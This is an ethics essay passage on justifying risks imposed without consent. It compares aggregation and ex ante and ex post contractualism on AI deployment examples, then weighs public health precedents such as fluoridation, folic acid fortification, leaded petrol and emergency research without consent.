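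The same question weakens the reply about catastrophe. The farmer's translations may well justify the risk that her chatbot will sometimes mistranslate, but they don't justify the risk that a far more powerful system will kill her, because she could keep the translator if nobody built that system. Its developers would have to point to benefits the new system itself might bring her, such as a cure for a disease she is likely to get, and give her good reason to expect that she could get the cure and afford it.

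## Can a risk be justified to each person who bears it?

Much public policy treats a risk as acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, a rule that Hansson began with and found too simple. Some philosophers ask instead whether a risk could be justified to each person separately. The two tests can give different answers about an AI system even when everyone accepts the same figures.

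Suppose 100 million people use an AI assistant that gives each of them a benefit worth $20 and a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 100.

In one version of the case, the deaths are scattered. Each user's risk is independent of everyone else's, as it might be if the assistant occasionally gave someone fatal medical advice. Between 80 and 120 users will probably die, and the chance that nobody does is

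(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44,

which is practically zero. In the other version, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the assistant causes a disaster that kills all 100 million users, and otherwise nobody dies. Each user's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both versions, but in the disaster version it is almost certain that nobody will die.

### Adding up benefits and harms

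To add up benefits and harms, an analyst has to put them on one scale, which is often money. If a life is worth $10 million, then

expected benefit = 100,000,000 × $20 = $2 billion, and

expected harm = 100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

The assistant passes the test, as it would for any benefit above $10 a person. This method counts everyone equally and allows everyday activities that carry small risks, such as making toast. But it gives the same result in both versions of the case because it uses only the expected number of deaths.

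An analyst who thinks the disaster is worse could give extra weight to large numbers of deaths, for example by squaring the death toll, so that ten deaths at once count as a hundred times as bad as one. The expected score is then about 10,100 for the scattered deaths and 10 billion for the disaster, which makes the disaster about a million times worse. This goes too far, because a certain loss of 99,999 lives scores slightly less than 10 billion, so she would have to let that many people die to remove a risk with an expected toll of 100. A gentler weighting would avoid this result, but it is hard to say how gentle it should be.

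Avoiding disasters can also conflict with sharing risks fairly. Suppose that one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50% chance of death would be fairer, but it would create a 25% chance that both die. According to *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Keeney proved in 1980 that the two aims always conflict when individual risks are independent.

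The more serious objection to adding up harms and benefits, as with Hansson's Swedish factory, is that the total leaves out who is harmed. Suppose the developer knew the names of the 100 people who would die, perhaps because the assistant was certain to disrupt a rare medical implant. The total would barely change, yet few people would let the developer kill 100 known people so that everyone else could have a benefit worth $20.

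Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but only by making the passengers late. With enough passengers, the total inconvenience might outweigh the man's life, but it would still be wrong not to stop the train. One explanation is that the man would lose his life, while no passenger would suffer the total inconvenience, only their own delay.

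### Agreement that nobody gave

Contractualism builds this explanation into a moral theory. It holds that an act is permissible if it is allowed by principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. The best-known version comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and that different people's objections cannot be added together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A person with the implant would die if the developer released the assistant, while each of the others would lose only $20 if the developer did not. She can therefore reasonably reject a principle that allows the release, however many others there are.

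According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists hope to treat a person according to principles that she can be said to have authorised. But she has not actually authorised anything. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's bicycle while she is out and leaves twice its value in cash. Even if she had no good reason to refuse the offer, he still needed to ask her.

By consenting, a person can permit something that she could reasonably have refused, as a climber does when she hires a guide for a very dangerous route. Hypothetical agreement cannot give this permission. It is an argument that she has no good enough reason to object, and its success does not depend on whether she would actually have agreed, since she might have refused out of stubbornness. Endörfer explains that contractualists consider the reasons that people in a given position normally have, such as an interest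 in avoiding injury, rather than what particular people want.

A company that says its users "would have agreed" to a risk is making an argument that other people can check. Users can show that the argument is mistaken, although they cannot withdraw from it as they could from an actual agreement.

### Judging by prospects

Contractualists disagree about when to assess a person's complaint. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Each user of the assistant gets a benefit worth $20 and a risk that costs her about $10, so on this view nobody has a complaint against the release, whether the deaths would be scattered or all at once.

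Johann Frick developed this view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main argument, which concerns a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health scores 10, death scores 0, and life with one paralysed leg scores 8, then the expected scores are

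first vaccine = 8, and

second vaccine = 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

Every parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second vaccine. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can truthfully tell each family that they did what was best for its child, given what they knew. They could not say this if they chose the first vaccine.

This reasoning can give a different answer from adding up harms and benefits across people. If the second vaccine were certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors knew, each of those children would have an overwhelming complaint, and Frick would choose the first vaccine. For the same reason, an ex ante contractualist would forbid releasing an assistant that was certain to kill 100 known people.

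The view also explains why people accept some everyday dangers. In an example from Aaron James, another ex ante contractualist, ambulances are allowed to break traffic rules, even though this endangers everyone, because each person has a good chance of needing one.

However, the ex ante view gives known people strong priority over unknown ones. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between saving one named man from certain death and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each of the eight million has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so the man has by far the strongest complaint, and the view favours saving him. A regulator who followed it would rescue one identified victim of the assistant rather than repair a fault that would kill 100 other, unidentified users.

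Frick accepts that the view sometimes goes too far and proposes to supplement it with other principles, such as a concern for people's wellbeing in general. Rüger thinks this is ad hoc, and Francis suspects that once the extra principles can handle such cases, they make the ex ante view mostly unnecessary. That seems right about the lottery. But Frick's argument from the vaccines is still good when everyone faces the same risk and gets the same benefit.

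### Judging by outcomes

Ex post contractualists look instead at the harms that people will end up with, and they can do this before those harms occur. If someone is bound to die, they count her complaint against dying at full strength, even though nobody knows yet who she is. In the scattered version of the case, at least one user will die, and she will lose far more than the $20 benefit that anyone else would have to give up, so the developer may not release the assistant. Scanlon originally held this view, though Rüger notes that he later changed his position.

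Requiring that a risk be justified to each person who bears it could again lead to paralysis, since almost every useful activity eventually kills someone. Fried (2011) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that contractualist limits would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. In Fried's view, such conduct can be regulated only by principles that let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one, which is the kind of trade-off contractualists set out to reject.

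The ex post view also makes the answer depend on how many people are exposed. With a one-in-a-million risk for each user, the chance that at least one dies is

1% with 10,000 users,

63% with 1 million users, and

more than 99% with 5 million users.

A start-up could therefore release the assistant and then have to withdraw it when it became popular, even though no user's prospects had changed. The location of the line is also unclear. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1 in n chance of suffering it, and says this makes at least one victim nearly certain. But for large n, the probability of at least one victim is then only 63%.

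Francis objects that one user's complaint should not get stronger because other people run the same risk. Rüger has a good reply. Exposing more people makes it more likely that somebody will die, and whoever dies will be a real person who bears the whole harm. Headaches are different because no number of them adds up to a death for anyone.

In the disaster version, the ex post view may let the developer go ahead. Almost certainly nobody will die, so there is no foreseeable victim, and each user's complaint against death is discounted to a millionth of its strength. The view therefore treats the two cases differently, but it is stricter about 100 scattered deaths than about a one-in-a-million chance that 100 million people die together.

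| Test | Scattered deaths | One-in-a-million disaster | 100 known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits and harms | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, with extra weight on disasters | Depends on the weight | Much harder to allow | Depends on the weight |
| Ex ante contractualism | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ex post contractualism | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

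Curran defends the distinction with an example that uses nearly the same numbers. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. A philanthropist can either fund research that would halve that chance or treat ten patients who will otherwise die. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and there is no possible outcome in which it saves exactly 50. Curran concludes that someone who rejects adding up benefits across people should treat the patients. If the same risks were independent, the philanthropist could tell the ten patients that the research would probably save about 50 people.

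Francis reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar choice between saving 100 people from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million die. The risks to the eight million clearly matter if 800 of them, chosen by lottery, are going to die. Each person faces the same 1 in 10,000 risk from a single disaster that would kill them all, so that risk should matter just as much.

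Francis's conclusion is more plausible. Suppose a government faces 1,000 unrelated hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. Each hazard will almost certainly kill nobody, so on Curran's reasoning the government should always treat a few patients rather than prevent the hazard. If it does, there is a 63% chance that at least one hazard kills a million people. Someone who agrees with Curran could judge the whole policy rather than each decision, but then the answer would depend on which decisions they group together.

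Neither side has much to say about what many people find worst in a disaster, such as the loss of a whole community and of everyone who might have helped the survivors. No single person suffers that loss, so it is hard to express as one person's complaint.

### When nobody knows the risk

All these tests use a risk of one in a million, but that figure is someone's estimate. Suppose the developer believes it, outside experts think the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000, and the users don't know what the risk is. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is equivalent to a $1,000 loss for each user, and a $20 benefit is far too small to justify it.

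If the point is to give users a justification that they could not reasonably reject, the right estimate of the risk is probably the one best supported by the evidence, including evidence that the developer could have collected at a reasonable cost. Similarly, Rüger reports that Frick would let doctors give a vaccine without finding out which children it will fail, but only if the test would be very expensive. Neither the users' own beliefs nor the developer's estimate can settle the matter, because the developer could make the assistant more acceptable by keeping users ignorant and profits from a low estimate.

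Rüger doubts that ignorance should make this much difference. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. Someone must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages alive but permanently disfigured, with lives that score 9.5 out of 10. If the boxes are transparent, contractualists spare the person in the ordinary box. If they are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being that person, and her expected score is

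25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and

1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

The ex ante view therefore favours killing one hostage, only because nobody can see who it is.

An AI system could create a similar situation if the assistant always gave fatal advice to people with a certain rare illness, many of whom do not know they have it. Who receives the fatal advice depends on facts that are already settled. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that ex ante contractualists should discount a complaint only for objective risk, not for people's ignorance of the facts. Users with the illness would then have a complaint at nearly full strength, even if nobody could identify them. Much of the uncertainty about software is ignorance of this kind, as with the hiring program that always gives the same CV the same score, so this version of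 the ex ante view could forbid nearly as much as the ex post view.

Even when nobody can roughly estimate the risk, a prospect can still be fair if the benefit is large enough for every plausible estimate. A benefit worth $20 is enough for any risk up to 2 in a million, so users don't need to know the exact risk if it is below that. But if the estimates run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, the ex ante test cannot settle whether the prospect is fair, and a developer who simply assumes the risk is low has not justified it.

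A trial with volunteers would be easier to justify, because they can agree to run an unknown risk and their experience would supply some evidence. However, if each person's risk of death is one in a million, a trial with 10,000 people has only a 1% chance of producing a death. The developer would need about three million people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the danger is a single disaster that kills everyone, a trial might end without a death and the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

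### What averages hide

*Can Contractualism Be Saved?* objects that the ex ante view works only for a small set of stylised cases. The assistant is one of them so far, because all 100 million users have the same risk and the same benefit. Suppose instead that one million of them have an undiagnosed heart condition that the assistant tends to mistake for indigestion. Their risk of death is 1 in 20,000, and everyone else's is about 1 in 2 million. The expected number of deaths is still about 100, half of them in each group, and the average risk is still one in a million. For each person,

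users with the condition: $20 − $500 = a loss of $480, and

other users: $20 − $5 = a gain of $15.

The total benefit still exceeds the total harm by about $1 billion, so the assistant passes the test that compares totals. It fails the ex ante test, because each person with the condition would lose far more from the release than anyone else would lose without it. The developer would have to fix the fault, or at least stop the assistant from answering questions about chest pain.

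People who get nothing from a system have less protection under the ex ante view. Suppose that ten million of the 100 million never use the assistant but can die because of advice it gives to others. For each of them, the risk is equivalent to losing $10. If users bear the same risk but get a benefit worth $30, each gains $20 overall. Stopping the release would then deprive each user of $20, which is a larger burden than the $10 loss to each non-user from allowing it. The ex ante view therefore permits the release, but Hansson's criterion would forbid it unless the non-users got something in return from the wider system.

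As with Oberdiek's miners, an analyst could keep dividing people into smaller groups, perhaps until each user was either certain to be harmed or certain to be safe, and every case involved known victims. It seems reasonable to stop at differences that the evidence supports and that somebody could act on. The developer can act on the heart condition once it knows that the assistant misjudges the symptoms, even if no user has been diagnosed.

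### Paying the people who are harmed

Compensation could make the ex post view less restrictive, because a fully compensated victim no longer has the strongest complaint. Endörfer observes that contractualists, including Scanlon, James Lenman and Rahul Kumar, have mostly mentioned compensation only in passing, and argues that they need it.

The argument uses Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when a piece falls off a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for it. The airlines could promise that sum to everyone who is injured, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents now and nothing later. Beforehand, the promise is worth

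1/1,000,000 × $500,000 = $0.50

to each person, the same as the immediate payment. If the airlines offered a dollar now instead, the ex ante view would favour the dollar. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his money.

An ex ante contractualist might reply that most people dislike risk and would rather have the promise. Endörfer answers that a larger immediate payment would change their minds. Paying each person $10,000 would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten people likely to be injured would cost about $5 million. But contractualists can object only to what each contributor has to pay, not to the total.

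Another reply is that people would have a duty to help Jeb anyway. If this means only getting him to hospital, he is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it means making him as well off as he would have been if he had not been hurt, ex post contractualists could allow flying too, because they could count on the same help. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it forbids less.

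The two versions of the assistant case also differ in whether the developer could compensate the victims. Suppose each victim loses $50,000 in savings instead of dying. In the scattered version, compensating about 100 victims would cost $5 million, or 5 cents per user. In the disaster version, all 100 million users would lose their savings together, and compensating them would cost $5 trillion, which no developer could pay. A promise of compensation can therefore help to justify the scattered losses but not the disaster, even though the expected cost is the same.

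Endörfer accepts that the ex post view remains demanding when the harm is death, which no payment can compensate for, and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over people's homes. The view does allow some fatal risks that prevent a greater number of equally serious harms, such as when speeding ambulances kill one person but save two. An AI assistant that killed 100 people might therefore be justifiable if it saved the lives of 200 others, but not if it only saved people time.

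Payment does not justify every injury that money could repair. Endörfer imagines people who fire at strangers' legs with a revolver loaded in five of its six chambers and then pay whoever they hit. The victims could reject this however much they were paid, and Endörfer would say the same of discrimination. An employer could not justify biased hiring software by setting aside a fund to compensate the older applicants it rejects.

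Even when money could repair the harm, it is hard to know whom to pay if the harm shows up only in statistics, as with Hansson's chemicals. If 15 people have leukaemia and the chemical caused only five of the cases, a fund could pay each of the 15 a third of full compensation. The total would be right, but the five victims would get only a third of what they were owed. For the lung cancers, where the chemical caused five of 105 cases, each patient would get about 5%. The harder a harm is to trace, the more people share the money, and the closer the scheme comes to giving everyone 50 cents.

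Whether anyone can trace an AI harm depends partly on what records exist. A user who lost her savings on the assistant's advice may still have a copy of the conversation. An employer that discovers a fault in its hiring program could run old applications through a corrected version and find people it should have interviewed, but only if it kept the applications and the original scores. A developer or employer that keeps no such records cannot use a promise of compensation to justify the risk, because it could not find most of the people it had promised to pay.

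## What do public health measures show about exposing people without consent?

Governments exposed whole populations to small risks without their consent long before AI systems existed. Utilities chlorinate the water that most people in rich countries drink, and few of those people think they have been wronged. If some exposures without consent are justified, public health is a good place to find examples and learn what justified them.

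### All or none

Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because these have to be the same for everyone. A utility cannot supply purer water to one flat than to the next, and a government cannot write separate food safety rules for each shopper. O'Neill calls vaccination a hybrid case. British parents may refuse it for their children, and some did so at little risk because other children were vaccinated. But vaccination rates for measles, mumps and rubella fell, which left babies too young for the vaccine less protected.

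Public health measures show that consent is not always required. If cleaning a town's water required every resident's agreement, one refusal would leave everyone drinking dirty water, which the other residents would not have agreed to either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a British advisory report, similarly holds that a policy of doing nothing needs justification as much as any other.

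The argument does not justify every exposure that reaches everyone, since factory smoke also reaches everyone in a town. Savić (2025), in *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, imagines a government that adds a drug to the water to make people less hostile to one another. Everybody would enjoy the calmer society, and nobody could opt out of it. Savić argues that this would not be a public health measure. The example also shows that, although a utility need not ask each customer because it must treat them all alike, this is no reason to think that what it adds is good for them.

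O'Neill holds that consent matters because it assures people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, and that a policy that applies to everyone alike can still be honest. PLOS's *Bringing the Global into Global Health Ethics* reports that in a later lecture she proposed judging public health measures by justice, accountability and trust.

The argument also applies only to exposures that must reach everyone or no one. An employer can leave one applicant out of its scoring program and still score the rest, so it cannot use the example of clean water to justify scoring people without their consent.

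### Fluoride in drinking water

Fluoride occurs naturally in some water and protects teeth from decay. In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add it to its water supply. Researchers planned to compare its children's teeth for 15 years with those of children in nearby Muskegon, which added none. But the early results looked good, and the US Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation in 1950. Muskegon began adding fluoride the next year, so the researchers lost their comparison group.

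The benefit of water fluoridation seems to have been large at first and to have shrunk since. In studies from 1975 or earlier, children in fluoridated areas had on average 2.1 fewer decayed baby teeth, according to Cochrane's *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past*, which summarises a 2024 review. Later studies of 2,908 children in the UK and Australia found a reduction of 0.24, according to Dentistry's *Benefits of water fluoridation in decline, review finds*. That is about one tooth for every four children, and the true figure could be zero. The most likely reason is fluoride toothpaste, which most families now use. The review, *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries*, rates the older evidence as very uncertain. It includes only one later study of whether poorer children benefit more, and that study found no sign that they do. This weakens one of the main arguments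 for fluoridation, that it reduces health inequalities.

Fluoride can also mark the teeth, but a more serious concern is that it may affect children's brains. The *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024), a review by the US government's National Toxicology Program, reports that 18 of 19 high-quality studies found lower IQ in children with higher fluoride exposure. The reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that exposures equivalent to drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre are associated with lower IQ in children. Fluoridated water in the US contains about 0.7 milligrams per litre. The reviewers called for more studies of lower exposures, and Savitz, writing for a National Academies committee in *Review of the Revised NTP Monograph on the Systematic Review of Fluoride*, had said that an earlier draft could not support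 conclusions about ordinary fluoridation. There is no good evidence that water with 0.7 milligrams per litre is harmful, but the margin between 0.7 and 1.5 is not very wide, because people also swallow fluoride in food, other drinks and toothpaste.

American policy has changed quickly since then. Utah's ban on fluoridation took effect in May 2025, and Florida passed one the same month. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "basically forced medication", according to the American Dental Association's ADA News. Fortune (2025) reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop recommending it, although he cannot order communities to stop fluoridating. By August 2026 other states were considering bans, according to CareQuest (2026), an organisation that supports fluoridation. The Environmental Protection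 Agency (EPA) is also reassessing fluoride's toxicity.

The courts have not settled the matter. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre presents an unreasonable risk and ordered the EPA to act. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out that ruling in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because the judge had taken over the case by insisting on waiting for the National Toxicology Program's review, which both sides had agreed not to use at the first trial. He must now decide on the evidence from that trial alone. The appeal judges did not say whether the risk is unreasonable, and in August the challengers asked the Supreme Court for more time to file a petition. The procedural rule means that a court may have to rule on a population's exposure without the most thorough review of the evidence.

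O'Neill's argument partly answers DeSantis's complaint about consent. People who share a water supply want different things, so some of them must lose. But people who want to avoid fluoride need bottled water or a special filter, while anyone who wants it can buy cheap toothpaste. The burden on those avoiding it was easier to justify when fluoridation seemed to save two teeth per child and few families had fluoride toothpaste. It is harder to justify for a quarter of a tooth, even if the worry about IQ proves unfounded. The best remaining argument for fluoridation is that it protects children whose parents do not make them brush. Some towns have more of these children than others, so the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended local democratic decisions, which statewide bans prevent.

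### Folic acid in flour

Folic acid, a B vitamin, helps a baby's spine develop and prevents many neural tube defects, such as spina bifida. The evidence came from women who had consented to take part in a trial, which Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1991. All of them had already had an affected pregnancy, and some took folic acid while others did not. There were 6 affected pregnancies in the groups that took it and 21 in the groups that did not, a reduction of 72%.

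From December 2026, UK law requires millers to add folic acid to wheat flour other than wholemeal. The Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid* (2026) puts the expected fall in neural tube defects at around 20%. The UK has roughly 1,000 affected pregnancies a year, so that would mean about 200 fewer. More than 60 countries already fortify flour, by law or voluntarily.

A less intrusive policy was available, and the UK had tried it for decades. The government advises women to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from before conception. But the neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, when many women do not know they are pregnant, and Marshall (2026), in *A forgotten supplement*, reports that fewer women now take the supplement before pregnancy. Fortified flour reaches them anyway, though it gives them less. It will contain 250 micrograms per 100 grams, so a woman would have to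 eat

400 ÷ 250 × 100 = 160 grams of flour

every day to match the supplement, which is why the advice to take it remains.

Most people who eat bread fortified with folic acid will never be pregnant. They may benefit a little, since many people get too little of the vitamin, but the measure mainly helps others. This seems fair because it burdens them very little. The Food Standards Agency finds no health concerns from adding folic acid to flour, though people on certain medicines may need advice. Anyone who objects can read the label and buy wholemeal bread.

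The government's scientific advisers first recommended fortification in 2006. If it would have prevented 200 affected pregnancies in each of the 20 years since, the delay led to about 4,000 that were preventable. Nobody consented to the delay either, and affected families cannot know whether fortification would have prevented their case.

### Lead in petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Ethanol also worked, but the company could patent the lead additive and profit from every gallon. The additive went on sale in 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that didn't mention lead.

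People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to a lead additive for gasoline at a New Jersey refinery, and the US Surgeon General called a conference the following year. Critics warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Sales of leaded gasoline stopped while a committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over a few months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended that the government keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry.

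Independent scientists challenged Kehoe's conclusions in the 1960s, and in 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. As the United States removed lead from petrol, the average American's blood lead fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

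McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of living Americans by a total of 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person. No parent could have noticed a loss that small in one child, and the same is true of the chemicals Hansson discusses.

Leaded petrol fits O'Neill's description of an all-or-none exposure as well as clean water does, because nobody could choose the air in their own street. Nearly everyone also gained something from better engines. But drivers could have had those engines without lead, and the committee's short study could not have detected harms that take years to appear. The companies could keep selling leaded petrol without knowing how much damage it did, as long as everyone else accepted that it was safe until proven otherwise.

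### Research on people whom nobody can ask

Medical researchers sometimes experiment on people without consent, under stricter rules than those for most consumer products. Since 1996 an American regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed them to test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as someone unconscious after a car crash. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment must be one that could directly benefit her. Researchers must also have no time to find someone who could consent for her, and have had no reasonable way to identify her in advance.

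The researchers must consult representatives of the community where they will recruit, announce the study and its risks before it begins, and publish the results. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must tell the patient or her family as soon as possible that she is in a study and may leave it.

A trial in the 2000s showed why it matters to enforce these conditions. Northfield Laboratories tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on badly injured patients. It could have helped people in ambulances, which rarely carried blood. But patients continued to receive it for up to 12 hours in hospital, where real blood was available. Critics argued that the existing treatment was satisfactory there. Within 30 days, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6% of the others, though chance could explain the difference. People could opt out beforehand by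 wearing a blue bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial.

Other trials randomise whole groups, such as hospitals or villages. An American ethics board can waive consent for these if the research carries no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine check-up. The researchers must also show that they could not practicably do the study otherwise and that the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare. They can use identifiable records only if they need them in that form, and they must inform people afterwards where appropriate. A 2013 trial of this kind compared ways of preventing infection in intensive care at 43 hospitals. In the hospitals where staff washed every patient daily with antiseptic and treated their noses with an antibiotic ointment, bloodstream infections fell by 44%. The Zurich team's experiment on Reddit would have had trouble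 meeting the conditions for a waiver, because researchers can study persuasion with volunteers.

*Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* sets out some writers' argument that consent rules should be relaxed because medical progress benefits everyone. Under the emergency rule, however, researchers may not try a treatment on an unconscious patient unless it might benefit that patient, no matter how much the research might help future patients.

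### What the defensible cases share

The better cases share several features, which overlap with van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology. Fluoridation has some of these features, and leaded petrol had almost none.

| Condition | Folic acid in flour | Fluoride in water | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to those exposed | Large for some babies, small for most people | Once large, now small or absent | Better engines, which ethanol could also have given |
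| Evidence before scale | A randomised trial with volunteers | A comparison of cities, cut short | A few months' study of about 250 men |
| A public decision-maker | National governments | Cities and states | Companies, after one brief official review |
| Monitoring | Registers of birth defects | Little recent evidence on harms | Mostly by the industry for 40 years |
| Least intrusive means | Advice alone had failed, and other flour is on sale | Doubtful now that toothpaste is common | No |
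| Ability to stop | Millers can stop adding it | Utah stopped within months | Sales can end, but lead stays in the soil |

These conditions can conflict. Gathering better evidence takes time, and people who would have benefited from a measure suffer while they wait. A measure can also meet a condition at first and later fail it, as with fluoridation, so approval should not be permanent.

Most people who eat fortified bread gain very little from it, so a more accurate condition of benefit is that the less a person gains, the smaller the risk others may impose on her. Doctors may expose an unconscious patient to a serious risk because the treatment might save her life, but someone in a group trial that may do nothing for her should face only a minimal risk.

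### AI and the same conditions

The employer's untested hiring program compares badly with public health measures because the employer gets most of the benefit, nobody has gathered evidence about its effects, and no public body has approved it. An ethics board would question a researcher who proposed to secretly score thousands of applicants to see what happened. But an employer that starts using a new program is not usually doing research in the legal sense, so it can expose more people than the researcher could, with less scrutiny.

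Developers of frontier AI test their models before release, and some publish long reports of the results. Many of these tests measure what a model can do, much as General Motors carefully tested tetraethyl lead on engines. They don't measure effects on the people exposed, such as whether a chatbot's users delay seeing a doctor. Developers could gather some evidence of these effects from volunteers first, as the folic acid researchers did, and then release a product in some places before others. If everyone gets the product at once, developers lose the comparison, as the fluoride researchers did when Muskegon also fluoridated its water.

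Companies usually decide for themselves when to deploy an AI system. Exceptions include public hospitals that choose their own tools and places where robotaxis need an official permit. A public body can decide badly, as the 1925 committee showed, but exposed people can at least demand its reasons and vote out the politicians responsible.

AI should be easier to monitor than fluoride, since software can record every decision it makes. But the company usually holds the records, much as the lead industry once controlled most of the research on lead. Outside auditors also need personal data. They cannot find age bias in a hiring program, for example, without learning the applicants' ages. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepts that health authorities may collect data on infectious disease without consent if the data are anonymised and the invasion of privacy is limited, or if collecting identifiable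 data prevents significant harm to others. A similar rule could let an auditor check a hiring program but would not let the employer keep the data for other purposes. *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* warns that researchers and authorities have no "carte blanche" even when they do not need to ask for consent.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics uses an "intervention ladder" to judge whether a measure is the least intrusive. The ladder runs from doing nothing, through informing people and changing the default option, to removing choice altogether, and each higher rung needs a stronger justification. An employer that secretly uses a program to score every applicant is on the top rung, although it could tell applicants about the program and let them choose a human reader. A robotaxi company cannot offer pedestrians a similar choice, but it can make its cars drive more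 slowly or avoid the streets around schools.

AI systems differ most in how easily exposure can be stopped. If a chatbot runs on a company's own servers, the company can switch it off within hours, faster than any city could change its water supply. But the company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so exposure to that model is harder to end, more like exposure to lead in soil.

### Medical AI

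The best reply in defense of AI is that some systems are much more like folic acid than lead. If a tool helps doctors find disease earlier, it may improve the prospects of nearly every patient, including those who have never heard of it. Requiring more evidence before using it would then harm some patients, as the delay in fortifying flour harmed families.

Sweden's MASAI trial supports this reply. Researchers told women about the study in their invitations to breast screening. Those who did not opt out had their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI system. Among nearly 106,000 women, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other. The rate of false alarms was about the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding them is not always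 a benefit, but a woman invited for screening would still have good reason to want the AI-supported reading.

The MASAI trial is persuasive because it met most of the conditions. The women stood to benefit from the AI, knew about it and could refuse it, and the trial compared outcomes before clinics adopted the system everywhere. A hospital that buys an untested sepsis warning system cannot use this evidence to justify it, and neither can an employer that adopts an untested AI system. The trial also shows that gathering evidence need not mean a long delay, because half the women got the AI-supported reading while researchers were still testing it.

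Success could still weaken one of the conditions, the ability to stop using the AI. If screening services respond to the lighter workload by training fewer radiologists, they may be unable to do without the AI after ten years, even if a later version starts to miss cancers. To remain able to stop, a service would have to keep paying for more radiologists than it seems to need.

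## Does it matter who bears the risk and who decides?

Politicians who require folic acid in flour eat the same bread as everyone else, but the people who choose the site for a landfill or a power station rarely live next to it. Campaigners for environmental justice, a movement that began in the United States, ask who lives near these sites and whether those people had a say in the decision.

### Warren County

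In 1978 a contractor secretly dumped oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of North Carolina's roads. The state chose to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, where most residents were Black and many were poor. Residents said the state had picked them because they had little political power, and pointed out that the groundwater many of them drank lay close beneath the site. In September 1982 they lay down in front of the trucks carrying the soil. Police arrested more than 500 people over several weeks, and the state still filled the landfill. About twenty years later it finished detoxifying the soil, which cost about $18 million.

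The protests led to research on whether Warren County was typical. In *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice compared postal areas with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities. Minorities averaged 24% of the population in areas with one facility and 12% in areas with none. Race predicted the facilities' locations better than income did.

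A comparison like this cannot show whether companies built waste facilities in minority neighbourhoods or poorer people moved in later because housing near the waste was cheap. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha tested both explanations in *Which came first, people or pollution?* (2015), using facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. They found that companies had mostly built where the share of minority residents was already high.

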